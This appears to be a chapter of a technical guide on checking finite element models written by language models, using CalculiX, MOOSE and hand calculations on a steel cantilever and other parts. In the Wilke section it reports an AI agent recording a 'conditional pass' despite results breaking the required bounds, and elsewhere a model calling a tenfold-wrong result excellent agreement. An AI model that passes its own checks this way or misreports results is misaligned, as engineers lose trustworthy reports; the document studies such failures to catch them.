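| Support | Whole face at x = 0 fixed in x, y and z | ROOT fixed in all three; its nodes are in another file | Unresolved |
| Load size | 1,000 N in total | 1,000 N on each of five nodes | Violated |
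| Load direction | Downward | Direction 3, negative | Satisfied |
| Load area | Free end | All five nodes at x = 500 | Satisfied |
| Contact | None | No contact keywords | Satisfied |
| Type of analysis | Static | *STATIC | Satisfied |
| Large deformation | Off | No NLGEOM on the *STEP line | Satisfied |
| Own weight | Not stated | No gravity load | Unresolved |

The engineer can check the support by opening root.nam. The root face has 21 nodes in this mesh, so ROOT should contain 21 nodes, all with x = 0. The engineer also needs to decide whether to include the beam's own weight. The beam weighs 3.9 kg, which would add about 0.014 mm to the deflection of 0.95 mm. If the engineer decides to ignore this, recording the decision in the specification satisfies the item.

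The same table would reveal most of the other faults. Turning the section on its side (F1) swaps the spans in y and z, which the engineer can see because the specification gives dimensions by axis. A spread load (F4) has the right total but a different range of x coordinates. In an assembly, the engineer should also check which material each element has and whether touching parts can slide or separate. The thickness of a shell or the profile of a beam is on the section line, not in the node coordinates. By default, CalculiX writes these elements to the results in full three-dimensional form, so the engineer can also measure the thickness there.

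### Two numbers that look right

The solver applies the 1,000 N in the load line to each of the five nodes, which makes 5,000 N in total. The line looks right because 1,000 is the number on the drawing, but the correct value is −200 (fault F3). Abaqus' *Concentrated Loads* gives the format of the line as a node or node set, a direction and a magnitude, with no entry for a total. The CalculiX manual, *ccx 2.22*, confirms that the force applies to each node. Its cantilever example applies a force of 1 to a set of nine nodes, "yielding a total load of 9", and its buckling example multiplies a force of 48.155 by 21 nodes to get the full load of 1,011.3.

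Two more CalculiX rules affect the total (Dhondt, 2016, *CLOAD*). If two lines in the same step load the same node in the same direction, the solver adds the forces. If the second line is in a later step, its value replaces the earlier one, and loads on other nodes stay in place by default. So if a language model tried to correct F3 by adding a line with −200 below the old one in the same step, each node would carry 1,200 N and the beam 6,000 N.

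The density is wrong because of how the units depend on one another. Once the engineer has chosen newtons, millimetres and seconds, the unit of mass follows from force = mass × acceleration:

```
1 N = 1 kg·m/s² = 1,000 kg·mm/s² = 1 tonne·mm/s²

7,850 kg/m³ = 7.85 × 10⁻⁶ kg/mm³ = 7.85 × 10⁻⁹ tonne/mm³
```

The value in the file is the middle one in the second line. Someone who converts cubic metres to cubic millimetres correctly but keeps kilograms instead of changing to tonnes would get this value. The documentation for both solvers confirms the correct unit. *ccx 2.22* gives 7.8 × 10⁻⁹ for steel in a model in millimetres and newtons, and Abaqus lists tonne/mm³ for models in millimetres.

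A density of 7.85 × 10⁻⁶ is correct for steel if the file uses kilograms, millimetres and milliseconds, but then forces are in kN and the modulus of steel is 210. The engineer should therefore check density and modulus together. The square root of the ratio of modulus to density is the speed of sound along a thin bar, which is about 5,170 m/s for steel. The values in the file above give 164 m/s.

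It is hard to tell a model's units from the modulus alone, as two examples in *ccx 2.22* show. The manual's cantilever is 8 m long, in metres and meganewtons, with a modulus of 210,000 MN/m². The next example takes the same beam with a different cross-section and adds a density of 7.8 × 10⁻⁹, which is the value for steel in millimetres and newtons. The modulus is 210,000 in both systems. Without a compressive load, the lowest frequency in the manual's table is 13,096 Hz, which is correct for a steel beam 8 mm long. At 8 m it would be about 13 Hz. The manual gives the length in this example only as "8 length units", so this is not strictly an error, but an engineer who reused the file for an 8 m beam would get frequencies 1,000 times too high.

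The engineer should repeat the comparison after every edit, including corrections by the language model. While developing their agent, Taverniers and colleagues had a language model rewrite a whole input file to remove some warnings. The new file no longer contained the event that drove the solver, and the simulator stopped without taking any time steps.

### Rebuilding the equations from a MOOSE file

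Comparing thirteen items by hand is manageable for one beam but slow for a file with hundreds of entries. Song and colleagues automated the comparison for MOOSE, where the file also determines the equations. Their verifier can rebuild the equations from the file alone because each kernel or boundary object stands for a known term. It doesn't run the solver or use a language model to judge the file.

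One of their examples is the steady flow of water through porous rock, without gravity. The first line below is the equation for the pressure p, where K is the permeability of the rock and μ is the viscosity of the water. Multiplying it by an arbitrary test function ψ and integrating by parts gives the weak form on the second line, which has one integral over the volume Ω and one over its surface Γ, where n is the outward normal.

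```
−∇·( (K/μ) ∇p ) = 0

∫ ∇ψ · (K/μ)∇p dΩ  −  ∫ ψ (K/μ)∇p · n dΓ  =  0
```

A MOOSE file for this problem contains only a few objects, and each has a definite mathematical meaning.

| In the file | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Kernel `DarcyFluxPressure` | The volume integral |
| Material property `conductivity` = 1e-9 | K/μ, from 10⁻¹² m² and 10⁻³ Pa·s |
| `DirichletBC` on the left, value 1.0e6 | p = 1,000,000 Pa |
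| `DirichletBC` on the right, value 0.0 | p = 0 |
| No object on the other sides | No flow through them |

Suppose a language model doesn't divide by the viscosity and enters 1e-12 for K/μ. The pressure plot doesn't change, because a uniform K/μ cancels out of the equation when the pressure is fixed at both ends, but the computed flow is 1,000 times too small. The verifier would report a violated coefficient, with 1e-9 expected and 1e-12 found, without needing any simulation results.

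The verifier looks up each object in a table of kernels and boundary conditions and replaces material names with their values. It then puts both descriptions into a standard form, for example by adding together the two parts of a split diffusion term. Numbers match if they agree to within one part in a million. Formulas match only if their text is identical. Otherwise they remain unresolved, as do objects that aren't in the table.

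The report on one GPT-5.4 file listed two violations: a diffusion coefficient of 1 instead of 30, and a source term that should have depended on temperature but didn't. It also listed four items as unverified. Three of these concerned the cooling on one wall, because the type of boundary object was not in the table. The cooling could have been correct, and the report included an instruction for the language model to change unverified items only if the request required it.

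Song and colleagues tested the verifier by making 962 harmless changes to the experts' files, such as renaming a variable, reordering blocks or moving a constant into a material. The verifier accepted all of them. A simpler program that compared objects and parameters directly wrongly flagged 742, too many for it to be useful in practice.

They also made 1,313 harmful changes, such as deleting a term, doubling a coefficient or reversing the sign of a reaction. The verifier accepted none of them. It flagged 1,286 in the right place and marked nine changes to material coefficients as unresolved, and the other 18 were deletions that left no equation to rebuild. To check the labels, they solved a sample of the altered files in MOOSE. All 77 harmless rewrites gave the same solution as before, and 75 of the 80 comparable harmful changes gave a different one.

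This is a strong result on a fairly easy test. Each harmful file was a correct file with one deliberate change, whereas a language model can make several related errors at once. The verifier also used the same table to read the expert's file and the altered file, so an error in the table could affect both readings and go unnoticed. The solver runs would reveal some such errors but covered only a sample.

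The method doesn't work directly on CalculiX or Abaqus input files, because they don't list the terms of the equations. The element type and the analysis keyword determine the equations, which is why the cantilever table includes both. Song and colleagues expect that the same comparison could work for FEniCS and several similar languages, in which the user writes the equations term by term.

A file can match its specification in every item and still give a wrong answer. The verifier doesn't assess the mesh, the convergence of the solver or the discretisation error, and it ignores the coordinate system. The same limits largely apply to a comparison by hand. F6 passes unless the specification names an element type, and even then the comparison doesn't show whether the elements are small enough. The element's name doesn't fully describe its behaviour either. According to *ccx 2.22*, most programs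 modify their linear elements to correct known weaknesses, and each vendor does this differently. The same linear mesh can therefore give different results in two programs.

The comparison can also raise false alarms. In one case the verifier flagged a file that described an elastic bar with an equivalent diffusion equation, although the solution was correct. Likewise, if the file is in metres and the specification is in millimetres, an engineer should convert the values before marking anything as violated.

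### When the specification is wrong

Even a flawless comparison can do damage if the specification contains an error. Song and colleagues showed this when they used their verifier to help language models correct their own files. Each model extracted a specification from the request, wrote the file, and then had one chance to repair it using the verifier's list of differences between the file and that specification. The model did not have access to an expert's version at this stage.

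The files got worse for three of the seven models. The researchers then corrected the errors in these models' extracted specifications step by step and repeated the repairs from the same starting files. Each score below is the weighted share of items that match the expert's version, so a perfect file scores 1.

| Language model | Before repair | Own reading | One third corrected | Two thirds corrected | All corrected |
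|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.811 | 0.778 | 0.818 | 0.843 | 0.864 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.620 | 0.607 | 0.666 | 0.699 | 0.711 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.759 | 0.715 | 0.751 | 0.776 | 0.792 |

"All corrected" covers every error that the program could match to an entry in the expert's version.

The models made their files worse by following the verifier's list of differences. In 28 of the 35 cases where GPT-5.4 mini's file lost points, the verifier had reported a difference from the misread specification, and the model removed it by adding a new error to the file. When the models reviewed their own files against the same specification, this happened in none of the 220 cases for GPT-5.4 mini and in 2 for GPT-5.4. This vaguer check did less harm because the models applied their misreadings less thoroughly.

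With the corrected specifications, the list worked better than the models' own review, which raised GPT-5.4 only to 0.826. GPT-6 Sol had benefited from the list even with its own reading, and improved further with the expert's specification, from 0.840 to 0.911. These models again ran without reasoning, so the effect sizes may differ in ordinary use.

Running the repaired files would not have shown that the repair had made them worse on average. After the repair based on GPT-5.4's own reading, 143 of its files ran, up from 132, even though their average score had fallen.

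Misreadings were common. GPT-5.4's specifications were the most accurate of the seven models', but only 58 of the 220 it extracted needed no correction. Some of the errors may be notational, because the models had to write each coefficient in MOOSE's sign convention, but a wrong sign does as much harm as a wrong value once a program enforces it.

F8, the misread load, is an error of this kind. The language model writes 1,000 N instead of 10,000 N in both its summary and its file, so every item matches when the engineer compares the two. The engineer would find the error by comparing the file with a specification written from the requirements. The file can also have the correct load when only the summary is wrong, and a repair based on the summary would then introduce an error into the file.

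Engineers misread requirements too, and MooseBench's expert files needed corrections, so a second person should check the specification against the drawing. This takes much less time than checking the input file.

Asking the engineer to confirm the language model's summary helps only if the engineer checks it against the requirements. Yarmohamadi's assistant displays all its values and waits for approval before it runs Code_Aster, an open-source finite element program. It can then compare the results with a beam formula and with a second program, OpenSees. But both checks take their inputs from the Code_Aster files, so a wrong load in those files would affect all three results.

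In the thesis's first test case, the request gives a load of 1,500 N at the middle of a beam, but the results are for 15,000 N. The deflection is 7.23 mm and each support carries 7,500 N, ten times the correct values for 1,500 N. All three methods agreed to within 1 per cent, and the language model wrote in its summary that the agreement was excellent. The 1,500 N is probably a typing error, since later cases give the load on the same beam as 15 kN, but the three methods would have agreed just as well if the language model had misread the load.

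## Predicting the answer by hand calculation

For the 1,500 N load in Yarmohamadi's test request, the beam formula gives a deflection of 0.72 mm. An engineer who had worked this out beforehand would have seen that the reported 7.23 mm was ten times too large.

A hand calculation is an independent check only if its inputs come from the specification. Machine Design's *Estimating FEA results* adds that the estimate should not depend on finite elements. The calculation also shouldn't come from the language model that wrote the file, because a language model that misread the request would probably repeat the misreading in its hand calculation. This applies even to language models that are good at mechanics, such as the four that solved all 52 standard mechanics problems in Yang and Wang's *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026).

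### Writing the prediction down first

If an engineer chooses a formula to fit the solver's result, their agreement is almost worthless as evidence, even when the formula is correct, because the engineer would probably have found a matching formula for a wrong model too. Suppose the solver reports 0.64 mm for the reference cantilever (fault F6), and only then does the engineer work out that it should be 0.95 mm. The engineer could easily explain the difference by assuming that the wall grips the first 63 mm of the beam, since a free length of 437 mm gives 0.64 mm. If the solver reports 0.36 mm instead (F4), the formula for a spread load gives the same value.

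Physicists have long known that people can unconsciously look for the corrections that move a result in the direction they want. The University of British Columbia's *Blind Analyses* quotes a warning about this from the Physical Review of 1932. It also describes how Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. He left one angle in the formula at a nominal 340°, finished the rest of the analysis, and only then measured the true angle and put it in. Stanford News (2015) reports that Robert MacCoun and Saul Perlmutter called for wider use of blind analysis, in which researchers do not know their results until the analysis is mostly done.

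Engineers need to write the prediction down before they see the result. An agent may build the model, run it and report the deflection within minutes, so the engineer should either make the prediction before sending the request or tell the agent to save the results without reporting them. The note should give each quantity, where to read it in the model, the expected value, and the lowest and highest values the engineer will accept. An Ansys course also has its users list the assumptions behind the beam formula before they start the program. Those assumptions determine how wide the tolerance needs to be.

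### The reference cantilever in numbers

A beam's resistance to bending depends on its second moment of area, I, which measures how far the material lies from the middle of the section. P is the load, L the length, b the width and h the depth:

```
I                  = b·h³/12                      = 208,333 mm⁴
bending deflection = P·L³/(3·E·I)                 = 0.952 mm
shear deflection   = P·L/(k·G·A)                  = 0.007 mm
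stress at the wall = M·c/I                        = 60 MPa
first frequency    = (1.875²/2π)·√(E·I/(ρ·A·L⁴))  = 167 Hz
```

G is the shear modulus, E/(2(1 + ν)), or about 80,800 MPa for this steel. A is the cross-sectional area (1,000 mm²), and k is 5/6 for a rectangle. M is the bending moment at the wall (P·L), c is half the depth, and ρ is the density.

The bending formula assumes that each cross-section stays flat and at right angles to the bent axis. This ignores shear, which adds 0.8 per cent to the deflection. The formula also assumes that the deflection is small and the steel stays elastic. Both assumptions are safe here because the tip tilts by only 0.16 degrees and the stress is 60 MPa. The beam's own weight would add 1.5 per cent. A perfectly rigid wall makes the beam very slightly stiffer by preventing the steel from thinning at the root. These effects are small, so the engineer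 can predict 0.96 mm and accept anything from 0.93 to 0.99 mm.

The stress needs more care because the formula assumes that it varies in a straight line from top to bottom, which isn't true next to the wall. At the sharp edge of a rigid support, the computed stress can keep rising as the elements get smaller. Ansys' *Pre-Analysis & Start-Up* tells users to expect a three-dimensional cantilever to match beam theory in deflection, with shear included, but not in the stress at the wall. The wall's effect on the stress fades within about one beam depth, so it is better to predict the stress 100 mm away, where the bending moment is 400,000 N·mm and the formula gives 48 MPa. A tolerance of 3 per cent is reasonable there but too strict at the wall.

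The frequency formula also applies to slender beams. In *Through-thickness diffusion and viscoelastic relaxation in coated-beam chemical sensors* (2026), finite element frequencies for a beam 1 mm thick agreed with the formula to within 0.03 per cent. The reference cantilever is only ten times as long as it is deep, so shear and the rotation of the cross-sections lower its frequency by a little under 1 per cent. An interval of 162 to 169 Hz allows for this. The prediction must also give the direction of motion, because the beam has a separate sideways vibration at 67 Hz.

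The table shows which faults put each quantity outside its interval. For F8, the intervals come from the specified load of 10,000 N, so the expected deflection is 9.6 mm and the expected stress is 480 MPa.

| Fault | Deflection | Stress 100 mm from the wall | First vertical frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, section on its side | Outside | Outside | Outside (67 Hz) |
| F2, modulus of aluminium | Outside | Inside | Outside (96 Hz) |
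| F3, full load on each node | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| F4, load spread along the beam | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| F5, sideways load | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| F6, linear elements | Outside | Outside | Outside (about 200 Hz) |
| F7, density 1,000 times too high | Inside | Inside | Outside (5.3 Hz) |
| F8, misread load | Outside | Outside | Inside |

The engineer cannot detect F2 from the stress, because the bending moment and the stress depend only on the load and the shape of the beam, not on the modulus. No static result can be used to detect F7. The engineer can detect F1 from the frequencies only by also checking the direction of the motion, since the correct beam and the beam turned on its side both have frequencies of 67 and 167 Hz.

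Checking the deflection reveals any fault that checking the stress would reveal when a file contains only one, but the stress check is still needed because two faults can nearly cancel in the deflection. Using the modulus of aluminium makes the beam three times as flexible, and spreading the load along the length reduces the deflection to three eighths. Together they give a deflection of 1.07 mm, only 12 per cent above the correct value, while the stress 100 mm from the wall is 19 MPa instead of 48 MPa. An engineer who checked only the deflection, with a tolerance of 15 per cent, would miss both faults.

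The three quantities combine the inputs in different ways:

```
deflection  ∝  P·L³/(E·b·h³)
stress      ∝  P·L/(b·h²)
frequency   ∝  (h/L²)·√(E/ρ)
```

Errors that cancel in one result usually don't cancel in others, so an engineer should predict at least one quantity that depends on stiffness, one that measures strength and one that depends on mass.

### How wide the tolerance should be

*A Common Sense Approach to Stress Analysis and Finite Element Modeling*, from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, recommends only a rough hand calculation. This saves time, but a wide interval makes agreement weaker evidence. We can use the eight faults to estimate roughly how much weaker the evidence is, if we assume that they are equally common and that the correct model always passes.

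| Accepted deflection | Faults that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Within 3 per cent | F7 | 8 |
| Within a factor of 2 | F6, F7 | 4 |
| Within a factor of 4 | F2, F4, F6, F7 | 2 |

If half of all generated models are correct, passing the check raises the probability that a given model is correct to 89 per cent with the narrow interval and 67 per cent with the widest. An interval narrower than the assumptions justify is no better, because correct models then fail and the engineer learns to ignore failures.

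### Parts with no exact formula

Few real parts are uniform beams in rigid walls, but an engineer can often bound the answer with two simpler models. In a linear elastic structure under a single load, stiffening any part or adding a support never increases the deflection at the load point in the load's direction. A model that is stiffer than the real part everywhere therefore gives a lower bound on this deflection, and one that is softer everywhere gives an upper bound.

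A beam with the same section as the reference cantilever is 1,000 mm long, bolted down at both ends and loaded with 1,000 N in the middle. Nobody knows exactly how much the bolted ends can rotate. If they cannot rotate at all, the deflection is PL³/(192EI), or 0.12 mm. If they rotate freely, it is PL³/(48EI), or 0.48 mm. The true value lies between these limits as long as the ends don't sink. Because the upper limit is four times the lower, this check would catch wrong units but could miss a doubled load.

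Stresses do not follow the same rule, because making a part stiffer can increase the force it carries. In the bolted beam, stiffer ends lower the bending stress in the middle from 30 to 15 MPa but raise it at the ends from zero to 15 MPa, so the engineer has to work out each stress in both models.

Linear problems also allow superposition, which means calculating the effect of each load separately and adding the results. If the load on the reference cantilever acts 10 degrees away from vertical, it has a vertical part of 985 N and a sideways part of 174 N. The vertical part moves the tip down by 0.94 mm. The sideways part is much smaller but moves the tip further, by 1.03 mm, because the beam is 6.25 times more flexible in that direction. The stresses from the two parts add up to about 85 MPa at one corner of the root. A small error in the direction of a load can therefore cause a large error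 in the result.

### A plate with a hole

A stress concentration factor is the ratio of the peak stress at a hole or notch to a nominal stress calculated as if there were no concentration. *Stress and Strain Concentration at a Circular Hole in an Infinite Plate* (Stowell, 1950) gives the standard value of three for a circular hole in an infinite elastic plate under tension, where the nominal stress is the applied stress. The factor doesn't depend on the size of the hole as long as the plate is much wider than the hole. Plastic deformation lowers the factor.

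A steel plate 100 mm wide and 10 mm thick has a central hole 20 mm in diameter and carries a tension of 50,000 N. The stress far from the hole is 50 MPa. In an infinitely wide plate, the peak stress at the hole would be 3 × 50 = 150 MPa. The finite width raises the peak, so it is at least 150 MPa. The average stress across the remaining steel beside the hole is 50,000/(80 × 10) = 62.5 MPa. The stress concentration factor based on this net stress is at most 3, so the peak is at most 3 × 62.5 = 187.5 MPa.

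A formula in AmesWeb's *Central single circular hole in finite width plate* narrows this down. It gives the factor on the net stress for a hole of diameter d in a plate of width D:

```
Kt = 3.000 − 3.140·(d/D) + 3.667·(d/D)² − 1.527·(d/D)³
   = 2.51 for d/D = 0.2

peak stress = 2.51 × 62.5 MPa = 157 MPa
```

The engineer might accept a peak stress of 150 to 165 MPa, which runs from the theoretical lower bound to about 5 per cent above the estimate. The peak is far enough below the yield stress of 355 MPa for the elastic formula to apply.

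A result below the interval can come from how the stresses are smoothed for plotting, even if the input is correct. Upadhyay and Reinhart found that one common way of converting stresses into a smooth plot lowers the peak at a hole by 10 to 15 per cent. In this plate, that would reduce 157 MPa to between 133 and 141 MPa. When they converted the stress components separately and then calculated the combined stress at the critical point, they obtained the theoretical factor of 3.

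A model with an error can also give a peak stress inside the interval. If the language model draws the hole with a diameter of 10 mm instead of 20 mm, the peak falls only from 157 to 151 MPa and stays inside the interval. The engineer would need to measure the hole or compare the file with the drawing to find this error.

### When the result falls outside

The engineer should first recheck the prediction, because it may be wrong even when the model is right. The online tutorial *Example* gives an expected deflection of 0.127 mm and stress of 30 MPa for a steel cantilever 200 mm long, 20 mm wide and 10 mm deep under a load of 100 N. Its own formulas give 0.762 mm and 60 MPa. The tutorial treats a deviation of more than 5 per cent as a sign of a faulty setup, so a reader with a correct model would look for an error that didn't exist. The 30 MPa would be correct for the same bar turned on its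 edge, which is the kind of mix-up behind F1.

If the prediction is sound, the ratio of the computed value to the predicted value often indicates the fault. In the cantilever, the ratio is 6.25 for F1, which is (50/20)². It is 3 for F2, the ratio of the two moduli, and 5 for F3, the number of loaded nodes. A factor of 2 may mean that half of a symmetrical part carries the full load, and a power of ten suggests an error in the units or a misplaced decimal point.

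Sometimes the interval itself is wrong, for example because the hand calculation left out a flexible joint in the part. The engineer can then revise the interval, but should keep the original in the record and test the new explanation on a second number. Wilke (2026), in *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling*, gives a case where one explanation passes this test and another fails.

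Wilke had agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 analyse a steel L-bracket from a photograph. The agents estimated that its horizontal arm was 125 mm long, 25 mm wide and 2.5 mm thick, and assumed a load of 200 N. Before the solver ran, one agent calculated bounds of 300 to 1,000 MPa for the stress and 3 to 25 mm for the deflection. Six of the seven runs then gave a peak stress above 1,000 MPa, the highest being 4,153 MPa. The run with the whole load at the tip also exceeded the deflection bound, at 33.75 mm. The rules required every result to lie within the bounds, but the agent checking them explained the discrepancies and recorded a "conditional pass".

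The agent attributed the high stresses to the edges of the fixed screw holes, where the theoretical stress is infinite. If so, the peak stress should rise as the mesh gets finer, and it rose from 1,166 to 1,651 MPa. The stress at the bend, away from the holes, should still match the hand calculation of 480 MPa, and Wilke reports that the average stress there did.

The explanation for the extra deflection was that the bend and the screw fixings are flexible. With the load spread along the arm, the beam formula gives 7.5 mm and the solver gave 10.77 mm, so the bend and fixings would have to contribute the other 3.27 mm. Moving the load to the tip doubles the bending moment at the bend, which at most doubles that contribution to 6.54 mm, and increases the arm's own bending to 20 mm. The total should therefore be at most about 26.5 mm, but the solver gave 33.75 mm.

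The ratio of the two computed deflections leads to the same conclusion. It was 3.13, but beam theory allows at most 8/3 (2.67) if both cases have the same total load. Probably either the total loads differed or the spread load was uneven. One possible cause is an equal force on every node of a mesh that is finer near the bend, which would move the centre of the load towards the wall. The agents reported the factor of 3.13 as the effect of load type.

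Scaling laws offer another test when one result already exists. The deflection of a bent plate is inversely proportional to the cube of its thickness, so doubling the bracket's thickness to 5 mm should divide the deflection by 8. In Wilke's runs it fell by a factor of 6.95. The 13 per cent difference is acceptable because the bracket has holes and flexible fixings, so its deflection does not follow the cube law exactly. This test can't reveal an error that affects both runs equally, such as a load wrong by the same factor in each.

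### Heat through a wall

Heat conduction can be predicted in the same way, with thermal resistance in place of stiffness. ISO's *Thermal insulation* (1986) gives the resistance of a layer as its thickness divided by its conductivity, and adds the resistances of successive layers. It also suggests resistances of 0.13 m²·K/W for the air at the inner surface of a wall and 0.04 m²·K/W for the air at the outer surface.

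An example wall has 200 mm of brick with a conductivity of 0.8 W/(m·K) and 100 mm of insulation with a conductivity of 0.04 W/(m·K). The inside air is 20 degrees warmer than the outside air.

```
R = 0.13 + 0.20/0.80 + 0.10/0.04 + 0.04 = 2.92 m²·K/W
q = 20/2.92 = 6.8 W/m²
```

The formula assumes a steady state and heat that flows straight through the wall. A computed heat flow of 30 W/m² would suggest that the file gives the insulation a conductivity of 0.4 instead of 0.04. A heat flow of zero would suggest that the file has no boundary condition on the outer face.

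If timber posts with a conductivity of 0.13 fill 10 per cent of the insulation layer, some heat also flows sideways towards them. The ISO method therefore calculates an upper and a lower limit for the resistance. Assuming that no heat flows sideways gives the upper limit, 2.55 m²·K/W. Assuming that every plane parallel to the surface has a uniform temperature, as if heat could spread sideways without resistance, gives the lower limit, 2.46 m²·K/W. The heat flow must then lie between 7.8 and 8.1 W/m², a range narrow enough to catch quite small errors.

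The limits are much less useful when the materials' conductivities differ greatly. With steel posts of conductivity 50 W/(m·K) in only 0.5 per cent of the layer, the same calculation gives limits of 7 and 26 W/m². The later edition of ISO's *Building components and building elements* (2017) still includes an approximate method for mixed layers, with a correction for metal fasteners.

Density and specific heat do not affect any of these values. If the engineer also wants to predict how fast the wall warms up, the square of the thickness divided by the thermal diffusivity (conductivity over density times specific heat) gives the order of magnitude of the time, which for this brick is about 20 hours. A simulated brick wall that warms through in a minute has the wrong density, specific heat or unit of time.

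### Structures that seem too complicated

Engineers often use simulation because no formula fits the part, and the Sleipner A oil platform is a good test of whether a hand calculation is still useful in such cases. Its concrete base was 110 m high and had 24 cells, and the designers used a computer to check several thousand places under several hundred load cases. On 23 August 1991, a wall between the cells failed while the crew was lowering the base into a Norwegian fjord, and the structure sank. The loss was about 700 million dollars.

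In *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (2000), Collins, Vecchio and colleagues attribute the failure partly to a finite element analysis that seriously underestimated the shear force at the ends of the wall. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016) puts the underestimate at about 45 per cent and calculates the correct force by hand.

The method is to cut a free body, which means considering one piece of the structure on its own, with forces replacing whatever was attached to it. Here it is a strip of wall 1 m high that spans 5 m, with water pressing on one side. By symmetry, each end carries half the load, so a pressure of 1 N/m² gives a shear force of exactly 2.5 N at each end, no matter how stiff the surrounding concrete is. At the pressure that broke the wall, equal to 65 m of water, the shear force was about 1.6 million newtons per metre of height.

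The bending moment at the ends depends on the surrounding concrete. Assuming the ends cannot rotate gives an upper bound of 2.083 N·m, and the finite element value on a fine mesh was about 0.875 times that. For the force along the wall, the hand calculation gave a lower bound of 1.11 N, and the finite element value was about 10 per cent higher. NAFEMS considers the hand values perfectly adequate for designing the wall.

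The engineers who designed the replacement used slide-rule-era methods. They had designed the entire structure by hand, and the builders had finished most of it, by the time the new computer results arrived. Collins and colleagues conclude that simple hand calculations can always provide most of the important design parameters, however complex the structure.

This is slightly too strong as a general rule, since NAFEMS notes that forces which depend on the relative stiffness of the parts need further analysis. The hand calculation would also not have corrected the second cause of the failure, which was that, according to the design rules for shear strength, the wall would hold until 120 m of water, almost twice the actual value. But the underestimated shear force was an error in a global quantity, and half a page of statics would have revealed it.

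Hand calculations can miss local errors. Suppose a language model assigns the modulus of aluminium to just the last 50 mm of the reference cantilever. The bending moment near the tip is so small that the deflection rises by only 0.2 per cent. The stress 100 mm from the wall stays at 48 MPa and the frequency hardly changes, so the model still agrees with all three predictions. The engineer can find this fault by checking which material each element has.

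## Testing loads, supports, mass and units on the running model

Some properties of a correct model don't depend on its shape, so an engineer can test them even when no formula fits the part. The supports must carry exactly the specified load, a body without supports must be free to move, and the model must weigh as much as the part. Each test takes one or two short solver runs.

Aerospace organisations prescribe such runs partly because they receive models that somebody else built. Stockwell's *A Verification Procedure for MSC/NASTRAN Finite Element Models* (1995) sets out the steps for aircraft models from outside contractors. He assumes that the developer modelled the structure carefully, and his procedure tests only whether the model makes mathematical sense and has no obvious errors. An engineer can't assume the same care from a language model, so the expected values must come from the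 specification. Most published procedures are for Nastran, but according to NASA's *Finite Element Modeling Continuous Improvement (FEMCI)*, the principles behind the checks also apply to other programs.

### Forces, moments and energy

After a static run, the solver can print the reaction force at every supported node. In CalculiX, these lines in the analysis step do it for the reference cantilever:

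```
*NODE PRINT, NSET=ROOT, TOTALS=YES
RF
```

The engineer compares the total reactions in x, y and z with the specified load. The wall should push up with 1,000 N and exert no net force in the other two directions. The engineer then checks the moment about the root. Brick elements have no rotational unknowns, so the solver doesn't output a moment, but the engineer can calculate it from the horizontal reactions. The wall pulls on the upper half of the root face and pushes on the lower half. Multiplying each horizontal force by the height of its node and adding the results should give 500,000 N·mm.

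| Model | Vertical reaction (N) | Bending moment at the wall (N·mm) | Work done by the load (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,000 | 500,000 | 0.476 |
| F1, section on its side | 1,000 | 500,000 | 2.98 |
| F2, modulus of aluminium | 1,000 | 500,000 | 1.43 |
| F3, full load on each node | 5,000 | 2,500,000 | 11.9 |
| F4, load spread along the beam | 1,000 | 250,000 | 0.07 |
| F5, sideways load | 0 | 0 | 2.98 |
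| F6, linear elements | 1,000 | 500,000 | about 0.32 |
| F7, density 1,000 times too high | 1,000 | 500,000 | 0.476 |
| F8, misread load | 1,000 (10,000 expected) | 500,000 (5,000,000 expected) | 0.476 (47.6 expected) |

F3, F5 and F8 fail the force check. F4 has the right force but half the expected moment. F1, F2, F6 and F7 pass because, in a small-displacement analysis, the reactions of a cantilever depend only on the loads and where they act. A rubber beam would have the same reactions as a steel one. In a part with several supports, stiffness affects how the supports share the load but does not change the total.

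The European space standard, ECSS (2008), requires analysts to compare the total load in the model with the total reaction. All eight faulty cantilevers would pass, including the one with F3, where the load and the wall's reaction are both 5,000 N. In a sample spacecraft model in *FEA Model Checking Procedures* (Guerin, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), both totals are printed as 5,712.465 pounds. A mismatch usually means that the reaction total leaves out a support or that the model has a hidden connection to the ground.

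Calculating all three moments and adding up the reactions at each support separately can catch errors that don't show in the total force or the bending moment. If the language model puts the load on one side edge of the end face, the force and bending moment are right, but the load also produces a twisting moment of 10,000 N·mm. If the file restrains the tip vertically as well as fixing the root, the reactions still balance the load, but the wall carries none of it.

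The last column of the table is the work done by the load, which is half the load times the displacement at the load. For the correct beam, this is ½ × 1,000 N × 0.952 mm = 0.476 J. For F4, it is the sum over the length. In a linear static model, this work equals the strain energy stored in the material. The solver gets both from the same equation, Ku = f, so its two values agree in all nine models. A disagreement would point to numerical trouble. ECSS has a related test, which divides the work of the leftover forces, Ku − f, by the work of the load, with a typical limit of 10⁻⁸. Stockwell notes that Nastran flags this kind of ratio only above 0.001, although Nastran's maker considers values around 10⁻⁹ acceptable.

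Comparing the energy with the hand value of 0.476 J is more useful. It can reveal F1 and F2, though only because the hand value includes the correct stiffness. It can also reveal faults whose effects on the deflection nearly cancel. For example, a beam with both the modulus of aluminium and a spread load has a tip deflection only 12 per cent too high, but its energy is 0.21 J, less than half the correct value.

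### The model without supports

To look for hidden connections to the ground, the engineer removes the loads and supports from a copy of the file and has the solver compute the natural frequencies. A free body in three dimensions can move in six ways without deforming: three translations and three rotations. Nothing resists these motions, so their frequencies should be zero apart from rounding error. In Guerin and colleagues' spacecraft model, the first six frequencies are below 0.00001 Hz and the seventh is 14.8 Hz. For the reference cantilever, the seventh, for sideways bending, should be about 425 Hz. A two-dimensional model has only three zero frequencies.

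Extra zero frequencies mean that some part of the model can move without deforming. *Debugging Guide for Linear Analysis*, an article by viniciusgomes, an employee of the software company Altair, shows an assembly in which one component isn't connected to the rest and adds six zero frequencies of its own. The same happens when a mesh has two separate nodes at each point of a joint instead of one. A single extra zero frequency often indicates a hinge, such as the one formed by joining a plate to the edge of a solid. Guerin and colleagues warn against this joint because the nodes of solid elements don't resist rotation.

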